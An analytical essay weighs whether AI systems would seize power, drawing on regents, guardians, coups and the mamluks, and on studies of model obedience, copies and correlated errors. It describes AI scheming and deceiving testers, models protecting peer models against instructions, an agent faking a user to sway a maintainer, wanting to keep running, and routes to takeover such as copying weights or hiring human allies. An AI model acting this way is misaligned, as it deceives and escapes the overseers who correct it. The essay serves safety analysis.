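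Such tests can be worse than useless. Suppose the three types are equally common and the child hires someone who says agreeable things. Saints insist on visits to the dentist, so only half of them pass, while nine in ten of the sycophants and schemers do. The probability that a successful applicant is a saint is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 22%,

compared with 33% if the child had drawn a name from a hat. Making the schemers cleverer would not help the child, because they would only become better at passing.

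In Cotra's analogy, the child represents the people who train an AI model, and the interview represents training that rewards behaviour people approve of. A schemer resembles the deterred helper, who serves only until trying to take power is worthwhile. A sycophant can do harm without seeking power. Cotra's example is a financial adviser model that earns approval for high returns and learns to put its customers into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay very well until they collapse.

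The analogy explains why a child might fail to detect schemers, but not how many there are. A trillion-dollar company would attract many of them, much as easy corruption seems to attract dishonest applicants to government jobs. AI models are trained rather than recruited, and Cotra acknowledges that optimists and pessimists disagree about how often training would produce a schemer. Unlike the child, developers can also change a model's dispositions, read the reasoning it writes down and test it in thousands of invented situations. These advantages shrink if the model recognises the tests.

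### Guardians and officials

When an adult cannot choose a helper, for example because of advanced dementia, a judge may appoint a guardian to control that person's money, home and medical care. The person may be unable to notice a theft or complain about it. Unlike a child king, who grows up, they will probably never be able to hold the guardian to account. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, has documented guardians who stole from or neglected the people in their care, but it has not been able to establish how common this is.

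A court gives a guardian power over the principal, so a dishonest guardian doesn't need to seize it. Guardianship therefore shows how helpers behave once they have nearly complete control of a principal, which is close to the position of Hinton's AI mother. Some guardians clearly abuse that control and many others presumably do not, but nobody can calculate how often abuse happens. The court also continues to supervise the guardian, and a judge who reads the accounts is at least as capable as the guardian who wrote them.

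Government ministers face a milder version of this gap, since their officials surpass them more in knowledge than in general ability. The sociologist Max Weber compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and noted that officials protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret. He also thought that a bureaucracy would keep working for almost anyone who gained control of it, including an occupying army. Weber's officials do not overthrow the minister, but they may still decide a great deal by choosing which facts and options the minister sees. This is probably the nearest human precedent for Christiano's scenario, in which people keep their formal positions while their decisions matter less and less.

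### Is any human gap like the one expected with AI?

A regent may be far more capable than a ten-year-old monarch, but he is not far more capable than the other nobles, and a guardian is not far more capable than the judge. In all these cases, the weak principal benefits because many people who are roughly the helper's equals have their own reasons to watch him. If an AI system were more capable than every human, only other AI systems could do this, and they would protect people only if they did not side with the system they were watching.

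Child kings also grew up. Edward III of England became king in 1327 at fourteen, and Roger Mortimer, his mother's ally, governed in his name. Three years later Edward had Mortimer arrested and hanged. A regent who expected to answer to an adult king had reason to behave well, or at least to make himself useful. People will not outgrow their disadvantage relative to AI, and the gap will widen if AI keeps improving, so in this respect the person with dementia is a better comparison than the young king.

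Anno needed the child king Henry alive and on the throne because other people obeyed orders given in the king's name. A capable AI system that wanted control might have a similar reason to keep its principal in office, and to govern through orders that person signs, as long as banks, courts and armies accept only human authority.

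## The need for accomplices

Nearly every human helper would need several accomplices to take power. When Archbishop Anno kidnapped the young Henry IV, he needed men to push off the ship and allies to govern with him afterwards. A minister's secretary could change the passwords and lock the minister out for a morning, but the porters, the bank and the other officials would still obey the minister. A general commands far more force, but only while his soldiers obey him, and they may refuse if he tells them to arrest the president.

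The philosopher David Hume thought that even the harshest rulers depended on cooperation of this kind. He wrote that a Roman emperor or an Egyptian sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but must have "led his mamalukes, or prætorian bands, like men, by their opinion". Anyone who wants to turn those soldiers against the ruler has to win them over too.

### Why nobody wants to go first

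Suppose five officers command the garrison of a capital city, and a coup will succeed if at least three of them join. An officer who joins gets 30 if the coup succeeds and −100 if it fails. An officer who stays out keeps a post worth 10 if the coup fails, but loses it and gets 0 if the coup succeeds.

If nobody else joins the coup, an officer gets −100 for rebelling and 10 for staying loyal, so each does best to stay loyal. If the other four all join, the coup will succeed anyway, and the fifth gets 30 for joining and 0 for staying out. All five officers may therefore stay loyal or all five may rebel, and in either case none of them gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

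Which of the two happens depends on what the officers expect of one another. An officer should join if

30 × P(two or more others join) − 100 × P(fewer than two join) > 10 × P(fewer than three join).

If an officer thinks each of the others is 50% likely to join, independently, then joining is worth about −10.6 and staying out about 6.9. At 70%, joining is worth about 19.1 and staying out 3.5. Joining becomes the better choice above about 59%. Five officers who would all benefit from a coup may therefore serve loyally for years because each doubts that the other four would join.

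Would-be plotters could resolve their doubts about one another by talking, but raising the subject is already treason. The person approached can join, keep quiet or inform. Informing may bring a reward, and keeping quiet is risky, because somebody else may inform and the police will then ask who knew. If each person approached has a 10% chance of informing, a plotter who needs two accomplices has an 81% chance (0.9²) of not being betrayed. That chance falls to 35% with ten accomplices and 12% with twenty, whereas a helper who can act alone doesn't run this risk.

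Other people's scruples can also restrain an unscrupulous helper who needs accomplices. Suppose that scruples lower the payoff of joining by 40 for some of the officers. They will refuse even if success is certain, because 30 − 40 is less than 0. If three of the five feel this way, no coup can succeed, however ambitious the other two are. Byrnes roughly guessed that 1% of people are sociopaths or something similar, so a general in that 1% would still depend on soldiers who are mostly outside it.

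In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh uses 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to argue that real coups are coordination games. According to a review in Australian Outlook, he thinks plotters win by convincing senior officers that most of the army has already changed sides, and that brute force and popularity matter much less. In the garrison, a false radio announcement that raised each officer's estimate from 50% to 70% would make five loyal officers rebel. Singh also finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, presumably because a general's bluff is easier to believe than a sergeant's.

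The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that loyalty counted for more than messaging in one of Singh's own cases, which ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. The criticism is fair, but the two explanations are compatible. Expectations about whether a coup will succeed decide what people do only if they would join a winning coup, and some officers would not.

### Guards, slave soldiers and a general secretary

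Some helpers have found enough accomplices to overthrow the person they served. The Praetorian Guard, the household troops of the Roman emperors, lived together in one camp on the edge of Rome, so the guardsmen could sound one another out. They shared the same pay and complaints, and no comparable force was stationed nearby. In AD 41 some of their officers murdered the emperor Caligula, and the Guard proclaimed his uncle Claudius, who gave each man about five years' pay. In 193 guardsmen killed Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline, and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. But they had too few accomplices to keep him in power, and he lasted nine weeks. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the Danube legions, dismissed the guardsmen and replaced them with his own soldiers.

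The rulers of medieval Egypt tried to prevent conspiracy by choosing soldiers with no local ties. They bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, trained them as cavalry and freed them when they qualified. Such a soldier, called a mamluk, had no family in Egypt to conspire with. But he had grown up in barracks with other mamluks, who trusted each other more than they trusted anybody else. In 1249 the sultan al-Salih Ayyub died while Louis IX of France was invading the country, and the sultan's mamluks played a large part in the victory that ended with Louis's capture in April 1250. The new sultan, Turanshah, began giving their posts to his own men. This made continued service worth less to all the mamluks at once, which gave each of them good reason to think the others would join a revolt. The mamluks killed Turanshah within a month of the victory, and mamluks ruled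 Egypt until 1517.

Joseph Stalin's method was slower and much closer to ordinary office work. The Soviet Communist Party's leaders made him general secretary in 1922, when the job seemed largely administrative. His office handled appointments throughout the party, including those of local secretaries, who influenced the choice of delegates to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, to which Stalin answered, so he could help choose the people who supervised him. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note urging the party to remove him, but after Lenin's death the other leaders kept him on, partly because Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted his help against Trotsky. By the end of 1929 Stalin had defeated all three.

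Each appointment Stalin made was a routine decision within his authority. He did not have to ask anyone to join a coup, and the people who benefited had no plot to report. Historians disagree about how much the appointments themselves achieved. James Harris doubts that the secretariat was efficient enough to build a personal following, and thinks local secretaries backed Stalin largely because he protected them from rivals. On either account, Stalin gained supporters one at a time by being useful to them, which avoided the danger of being the first to propose a coup.

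Accomplices can remain a threat after they have helped someone take power. In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded Niger's Presidential Guard, overthrew the president. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought Tchiani's forces in the capital for several hours. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls this an apparent attempt to seize power, involving junior officers and frontline troops. In Madagascar, an elite unit that had helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009 turned against him in October 2025 and forced him to flee, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*.

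### How often helpers succeed

The criminologist Manuel Eisner examined the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. The University of Cambridge reports that 15% of the deaths were murders, or about ten for every 1,000 years of rule. The most common motive was to replace the monarch. In 969, for example, the wife and chief general of the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II killed him in his bedroom, and the general took the throne. Other killers were neighbouring rulers, people with a personal grievance, or strangers, so the 15% figure overstates how often helpers killed monarchs.

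A king with a 1% chance of being murdered each year had good reason to worry about his courtiers, even though very few courtiers killed a king. Suppose fifty people at court were well enough placed to organise a murder, and one of them organised each murder. Each courtier would then have had a 1 in 5,000 chance of organising one in any given year, or about 0.6% over a thirty-year career. Premise 1 of the argument from loyal staff, that human helpers rarely seize power, can therefore be true even where principals often lose power, because it takes only one of a principal's many helpers, with enough accomplices, to seize it.

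Modern autocrats face a similar danger. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, a figure that excludes rulers who died in office, retired or lost power by the regime's own rules. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites research by Frantz and Stein showing that coups account for roughly a third of all exits from office in autocracies. When democracies are included, coups accounted for only about 9% of all leadership changes between 1919 and 2004.

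*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts in 94 countries. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The Soviet hardliners who removed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed because they held power for only three days. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, also failed when he attempted a coup in 1962 but could not win support throughout the military.

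The success rate of one in two overstates the chances of an officer who is considering a coup, because plotters who expect to lose mostly do not try. Powell and Thyne deliberately leave out plots and rumours, which are hard to verify and which governments sometimes invent. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists conspiracies separately. It records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Successes make up 54% of attempted coups, but 41% if we count the conspiracies as failures. Nobody knows how many more plots ended when one officer cautiously sounded out another and got no response.

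The statistics suggest that the need for accomplices restrains coups, but to varying degrees. Powell and Thyne recorded 12 attempts in Europe, compared with 169 in Africa, and attempts worldwide became less frequent after the mid-1960s. Soldiers in both regions need each other's cooperation, so the difference must come partly from how willing they are to give it. Coups can also become frequent again quickly. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) counted two successful coups and one foiled attempt in Africa within eight weeks that year.

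### The guardianship dilemma

Guards have an advantage over other helpers because their job requires them to be strong and organised. A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to replace him, and weakening the guard may leave the ruler unprotected. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) describe this as one of the oldest problems of government. They argue that the usual reasoning about it is flawed, because a general who takes over the state also has to face its enemies.

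In their model, if the commanders are equally competent, each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Suppose the general's army has strength 4 and the ruler's own defences have strength 1, so a coup has an 80% chance of success. Loyal service under a surviving government is worth 0.5 to the general, ruling is worth 1, and attempting a coup subtracts 0.1. The army must then defeat an outside enemy, whoever is in charge, and the general gets nothing if it loses.

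If the enemy has strength 1, the army beats it 80% of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to the general and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54, so he rebels. If the enemy has strength 12, the army wins only 25% of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. The stronger enemy makes seizing power less valuable, because the general would probably lose that power to the enemy, but the 0.1 subtracted for staging a coup stays the same.

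A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can therefore arm her general accordingly. She has a problem when the general knows more than she does. If she gives him an army of strength 4 because she fears a powerful enemy, and he knows that the enemy is weak, he will use the army against her. If she gives him an army of strength 1, he will never rebel, but he will beat an enemy of strength 12 only one time in 13. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, not the threat itself, causes disloyalty. The model is a good fit for the mamluks who spared their new sultan until they had beaten the French, and it also fits two studies, cited in an erratum by McMahon and Slantchev, which found that coups were less likely during wars and crises.

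Niger fits the model less well. Its insurgency has grown worse since 2023, with attacks reaching the capital, yet soldiers tried to overthrow the government. According to allAfrica's analysis, a long, failing war can itself produce coups, because junior soldiers bear the losses and have little say in how their leaders fight it. The model cannot represent this because it treats the whole army as one general. It leaves out the coordination problem among his subordinates and the possibility that some of them will refuse or overthrow him. A guard can also bring about a change of government without attacking the ruler, by standing aside when a crowd arrives.

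McMahon and Slantchev disagree with scholars who think that dictators prefer incompetent officers because they are less dangerous. In their model, a ruler does better to hire a capable general and give him fewer soldiers, because she has to pay for extra soldiers but not for extra competence. By the same reasoning, a firm worried about its AI agent might choose a capable agent with few permissions over a less capable one with many. But the model assumes that the ruler knows exactly how capable her general is, and the owner of a very capable AI system may not know what it could do with few permissions.

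### Do machines refuse orders?

A person plotting to seize power needs accomplices, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do that work instead, it matters how often they would refuse.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared human and machine agents given the same dishonest instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report the results of ten die rolls. The writer earned one cent for each point reported, and so earned the most if the agent always reported six. Another 975 people acted as agents, and the researchers paid them extra for doing what the writer wanted. OpenAI's GPT-4 received the same instructions.

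In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, almost all human and machine agents obeyed honest instructions, but when asked to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the human agents and 93% of the machine agents complied. Many people gave up a bonus to report honestly. The machines still cheated when the researchers gave them instructions written for people, and many people still refused instructions written for machines, so the result did not depend on which kind of agent the instructions were written for.

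The researchers then tried a more realistic task, in which agents declared somebody's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, 26% of the human agents and 61% of the machine agents complied. The researchers tested three other models in both tasks: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Each usually obeyed when there were no added warnings.

A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness reduced dishonesty much less than a direct ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the writer's instructions. With three of the four models, only that ban made honesty the most common response in the die-roll task. Such bans would be hard to rely on, because somebody has to foresee each kind of misconduct and ban it, and a writer who wants the agent to cheat has no reason to do so.

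Köbis and colleagues measured obedience. The machines that cheated were doing what their principals asked, and the experiment gave them no chance to gain power for themselves. They met LeCun's standard for excellent staff. The danger was to third parties, such as the charity that lost its money. The models are also several generations old, and the sums were a few cents. Complying with a request to misreport a die roll is weak evidence about whether a model would help arrest members of a parliament. The models cheated less on tax evasion, which suggests that they are more careful when they recognise a familiar wrong.

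Even so, the difference matters for anyone who needs many accomplices. If a plan required ten agents to obey, and each decided independently at the rates from the die-roll task, ten people would all comply about once in 5,900 attempts, and ten machines almost half the time. This calculation is only an illustration. Independence is a poor assumption for machines because copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so the plotter might get every accomplice or none.

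### Seizing power with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed other people to fight for them and run the state, and that these people can refuse. In 1991, for example, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the men who had removed Gorbachev. The paper argues that if AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, a small group, or even one person, might take power without anyone else's cooperation.

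They describe three ways in which this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could openly deploy AI systems that obey only that person. Someone with access to training could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might pass on as it helped build its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks far better than their opponents.

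A human seizes power in these scenarios, and the AI systems are accomplices. But a president is also a helper, whose principal is the public. So an AI system that would never disobey its user protects only that user, and it could still make a seizure of power more likely by removing a restraint on the user.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outside experts check the systems for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several bodies that can watch each other. If the training worked, AI systems might be a better check on coups than people. Human refusal is unreliable. Weber wrote that officials would keep working for an occupying army, and soldiers may give in because they fear for their families or hear a rumour that everyone else has joined. A model that consistently refused illegitimate orders would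 not be subject to these pressures, and one well-made model could refuse in every ministry and barracks at once.

One weakness of this reply is that a plotter who controls an AI system's training can remove its refusal to help, whereas no general can retrain an army overnight. The proposal therefore depends on people outside the plotter's control being able to inspect the systems and object. The plotter would need accomplices in the company that trains the model rather than in the army, which may still be a useful safeguard if enough people at the company have to agree.

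The other weakness is that illegitimate orders do not always look illegitimate. Stalin's appointments were ordinary paperwork. A plotter could divide a coup among many agents so that one books transport, another drafts an emergency decree, a third suspends some user accounts, and none sees enough to object. Human officials can miss such a pattern too, though they may notice it by talking to each other. A system that refused whatever looked suspicious would get in the way during a genuine emergency. One that investigated and intervened on its own judgment would start to exercise the kind of power that people want to keep from it. Carlsmith's preferred system, which may refuse an order but does nothing to prevent its own correction, avoids the second problem but not the first.

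An AI system that sought power for itself would also need accomplices, at least for now. People run the power stations and data centres it depends on, and the banks and armies it would have to control. Some of them would report it. But it could also get help from people who didn't know its purpose, as the Claude agent tried to do when it created a fake user to win over a GitHub maintainer. Each job that passes from a person to an AI system removes someone who might have refused to help. Unless the replacement is at least as ready to refuse, both a human plotter and a power-seeking AI system would have fewer people to persuade.

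## Copying and shared dispositions

A human plotter needs recruits, who may refuse or report the plot, but an AI model might find accomplices among its own copies. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a company with enough chips can run the same weights many times at once. Each running copy, or instance, has its own task and text to work from. A human secretary can be in only one place, works limited hours, and has colleagues with different upbringings and different opinions of the boss.

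Copying AI helpers provides more labour, may make it easier for them to act together, and makes them likely to fail at the same time. These effects can occur separately. A conscript army has plenty of labour, but its generals must work hard to coordinate the soldiers, and one conscript may stay loyal while another deserts.

### More labour

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in DNA data. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the search used around 950 agents. Hiring 950 biologists for a single search would probably take a laboratory longer than the search itself.

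*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of today's most capable agents at once. The estimate is based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Running day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and nobody knows whether there will be enough demand to use it all.

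Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued from such numbers in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he set aside superintelligence and asked what AI systems of roughly human ability could do. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, they could run about 300 million copies for a year each, which is over 100 times the personnel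 of the US armed forces.

Karnofsky considered the objection that people could switch off the servers. He replied that the copies could earn money, recruit human allies to rent property for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. They would mostly behave well until the right moment to revolt, as a human population might. In the terms used earlier, they would be deterred helpers whose chance of success rises with their numbers.

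His argument shows what a vast number of AI systems could do if they tried together to overthrow people, which he deliberately assumed they would. He gave the same answer to the suggestion that the AI systems of rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. He wrote that if the systems were willing to coordinate against people, only the total numbers and resources on each side would matter. That is true, but the main dispute is over whether they would be willing.

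The copies' labour also belongs at first to whoever pays for the chips. If an engineer starts another thousand copies of a model and they all do as they are told, the model has gained no power. To use copies for its own purposes, a model would have to misdirect those already running or get its weights onto computers that its principal does not control. No human helper can copy themselves onto other computers, and a model's chance of doing so depends largely on how well its developer protects the weights.

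### Acting together

The five officers in the garrison example would all gain from a coup, but each joins only if he thinks the others are at least 59% likely to join. Suppose instead that the five are copies of one model, and that each knows this and expects the other four to decide exactly as it does. Then either they all join and each gets 30, or they all stay loyal and each gets 10. Joining is better, and none of them has had to propose the coup to another.

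This is an extreme case because it requires each copy to know that the others are copies facing the same decision at the same time, and it requires the officers' payoffs to mean the same thing to each of them. The same reasoning favours the principal when the model is loyal, since a would-be rebel who can't win over any of the copies has no one else to recruit.

Researchers have begun to test whether models treat their copies differently. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game in which two players each receive 10 points a round for 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player who contributes C when the two contributions add up to T receives

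(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it. Each player gets 16 in that round if both contribute everything, and 10 if neither contributes anything. A player who gives everything to a partner who gives nothing gets 8, while the partner gets 18. A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing, unless it believes its partner will make the same choice.

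The researchers told four models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. According to the results table, when both players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, each model contributed about two to three points more per round if told it was playing itself. When both had instructions to put collective welfare first, each contributed between 0.4 and 2.8 points less if told this. Simple loyalty to copies would have raised contributions in both cases. The increase under selfish instructions looks more like the reasoning of the five identical officers, but the paper's text contradicts the table and reports that contributions fell under those instructions.

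The effect was also fragile. In a second experiment the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons. No model's average contribution in those two pairings then changed by more than about 0.6 points. In the first experiment Claude Sonnet 4 had occasionally remarked that the constant reminders seemed to stress "the competitive framing", so the repetition may have caused part of the difference. In both experiments the researchers lied when they told a model it was playing a copy of itself, because the opponent was always a different model. The results are therefore evidence only about what models do when they think they are facing a copy, and that evidence is fairly weak.

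*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Most models cooperated with their own copies at least about as much as with other models. They may favour their copies, or they may simply be responding to how their opponent plays. Anthropic's leading models always cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated, and cooperated far less with one that always betrayed them. A model that plays this way will cooperate readily with its copy even without recognising it.

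AI agents do not automatically cooperate either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models that reason before they answer tended to free-ride in games with a common pot. They kept their own points while benefiting from what others contributed. This tendency would cause problems in a team of assistants, but it would also make it harder for them to conspire.

There is some evidence that models will disobey instructions to protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models it evaluated, from several companies, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers offered several explanations, including patterns learned from human writing and a general aversion to harming other agents. If the second is right, the models' behavior was misplaced kindness, but a model that protects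 an agent it is meant to report is still a poor monitor.

### What copies want

Two copies of one model may negotiate against each other, one for the buyer of a house and one for the seller. They share a disposition to serve whoever they are working for. If each has fully adopted its client's aim, they are opponents, and their identical weights make them no more likely to conspire than two solicitors who trained at the same firm.

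Identical copies of a model may have conflicting goals if their aims are selfish. Suppose that a model wants above all to keep running. If each copy cares only about its own survival, ten copies have ten different goals and may compete for the same chips. But if each copy wants the model to survive, and does not mind which instance does, all ten share a goal. Any of them would then accept being switched off to achieve it, a sacrifice few human conspirators would make.

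Copies are most dangerous when their shared weights give them an aim that conflicts with the principal's and refers to the same outcome for every copy, such as a world with as many paperclips as possible. Matthew Barnett doubts that AI systems would form a single coalition against people. His case is strong where their aims come mainly from users' instructions, but much weaker where those aims come from training.

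### Failures that occur together

Suppose each of ten human helpers has a 5% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them are disloyal is C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from ten. Adding this up for k from 5 to 10 gives a chance of about 0.006%, or one in 16,000, that at least half of them are disloyal.

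Suppose that ten helpers are copies of a model that has a 5% chance of being disloyal. Either all ten are disloyal or none is, so the chance that at least five are disloyal is 5%. This is nearly 800 times higher than if each helper independently had a 5% chance of being disloyal, though the average number of disloyal helpers is 0.5 in both cases.

Copies are safer when a single traitor can do the damage. The chance that at least one of the ten people is disloyal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for the copies. A firm worried that somebody will sell its customer list might reasonably prefer the copies. But seizing power normally takes many participants, and in that case the people are much safer.

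Real employees are not fully independent, so 0.006% is too low for any staff with a common grievance, such as the Praetorian Guard. Copies of a model do not always behave identically either, because each sees a different context. If each copy of a disloyal model independently has a 50% chance of acting on its disposition, the chance that at least five act disloyally falls from 5% to about 3.1%. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of at least five falls to about 0.16%, which is still about 25 times the 0.006% for the ten people. This protection disappears if something reaches all the copies at once, such as a news report or a message that one of them sends to the rest.

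An employer could also mix models. The table assumes that each model has a 5% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, and that all copies of one model behave alike.

| Ten helpers | At least one disloyal | At least five disloyal | All ten disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 40% | 0.006% | practically 0 |
| Ten copies of one model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five copies each of two models | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0.25% |
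| Two copies each of five models | 23% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |

Using two models nearly doubles the chance that half the helpers are disloyal, but the other half will probably be loyal and able to report them. Five models do much better, but only if their risks of disloyalty are independent. If a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method that every developer uses, had a 2% chance of making all five models disloyal, the chance of at least five disloyal helpers would rise to about 2%, even if each model's overall risk stayed at 5%.

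### How different are different models?

Nobody has measured how strongly disloyalty in one model correlates with disloyalty in another, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, which is easier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. The comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing would produce 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where guessing would produce 13%.

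Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An employer who picks the five best models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from five different companies.

Random guessing is a generous comparison, because a tempting wrong answer tempts people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with human forecasters. Over 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

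(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For the three models, the factor is about 0.85, so asking all three is worth about as much as asking 1.2 independent forecasters. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 0.47, so asking all three is worth about as much as asking 2.1 independent forecasters.

Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right just 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. When these models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

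Two models that make the same mistakes about Colombian law will not necessarily both seek power over the Colombian state, because models can learn the same errors from the same text and still have different aims. The results matter more directly for monitoring, where one model reviews another's work. Like a second clerk who misreads an invoice in the same way as the first, a reviewing model that shares the other's errors provides little protection. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

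### Testing and correcting every copy at once

Copies of a model share the same dispositions, which makes them fail together but also makes them easier to examine. An employer can interview a recruit, call two referees and perhaps test the recruit's honesty by leaving cash out. The recruit remembers each test, so a second test never has quite the same conditions as the first, and the findings apply only to that person. A developer can test a model in thousands of invented situations, start each one without any memory of the others, and apply the findings to every copy.

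Suppose again that 5% of candidates are disloyal, and that each test has a 1% chance of exposing a disloyal one. Ten clean tests of a human recruit lower the probability of disloyalty only from 5% to about 4.5%, while a thousand clean tests of a model lower it to about two in a million.

The calculation assumes that every disloyal model will eventually misbehave in a test, but a model that detects signs of a test may not. If one in ten disloyal models recognises every test and behaves perfectly, the probability of disloyalty cannot fall below about 0.5%, however many tests the developer runs. That is still about a tenth of the probability without testing, but the disloyal models that pass are the ones best at hiding their disloyalty.

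Rare faults also matter more with many copies. Three thousand clean tests would normally justify confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand situations of the kind tested. At a rate of one in a thousand, a secretary who met one such situation a day would lapse about once every three years. Under the same conditions, 950 agents would produce about one lapse a day, and 100 million agents would produce 100,000. Most would presumably be minor and unconnected, and the early ones would give the developer a chance to find the fault before it did serious harm.

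AI models are also easier to correct than people. A bank that discovers its clerks have been misleading customers has to retrain them one by one, and some will sit through the training and keep doing it. A developer can correct the weights once and replace the old version on all its servers. The correction will not reach copies that outsiders have downloaded or stolen, though, and a bad correction spreads as easily as a good one. If a developer released a model spoiled by retraining, like the one trained on bad computer code, the fault would not be limited to one worker, as it would be with a badly trained clerk, but would appear in every office that used the model.

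## Legal and professional accountability

The law tries to give solicitors reasons to behave well, because nobody can correct a dishonest solicitor the way a developer corrects a model. This works only if the solicitor owes the client a duty, a breach might be discovered, and the solicitor would dislike the penalty, since a fine doesn't deter someone who doesn't mind losing money.

In the threshold formula, a penalty lowers F, the value of a failed attempt. Courts can also make success less secure. If the manager of the family firm tricks the owner into signing over the voting shares, a judge can cancel the transfer, so the manager has to fool the court as well as the owner. But a general who has taken over the state can replace the judge, so the law is much better at restraining people who want to seize a company than people who want to seize a government.

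### How the law restrains a lawyer

Lawyers are a useful example because clients trust them with money and secrets and often cannot judge their work. An American lawyer owes each client a fiduciary duty to act for the client's benefit and not the lawyer's own. This duty includes loyalty, so a lawyer helping a couple buy a house cannot normally act for the seller too.

Lawyers must also keep clients' money in a separate account. A payment from that account to the lawyer's own landlord is then hard to explain, and in many states the bank must report an overdraft to the disciplinary authorities. These safeguards matter most for clients who would never notice a theft, such as a confused elderly person whose lawyer has sole control of the money.

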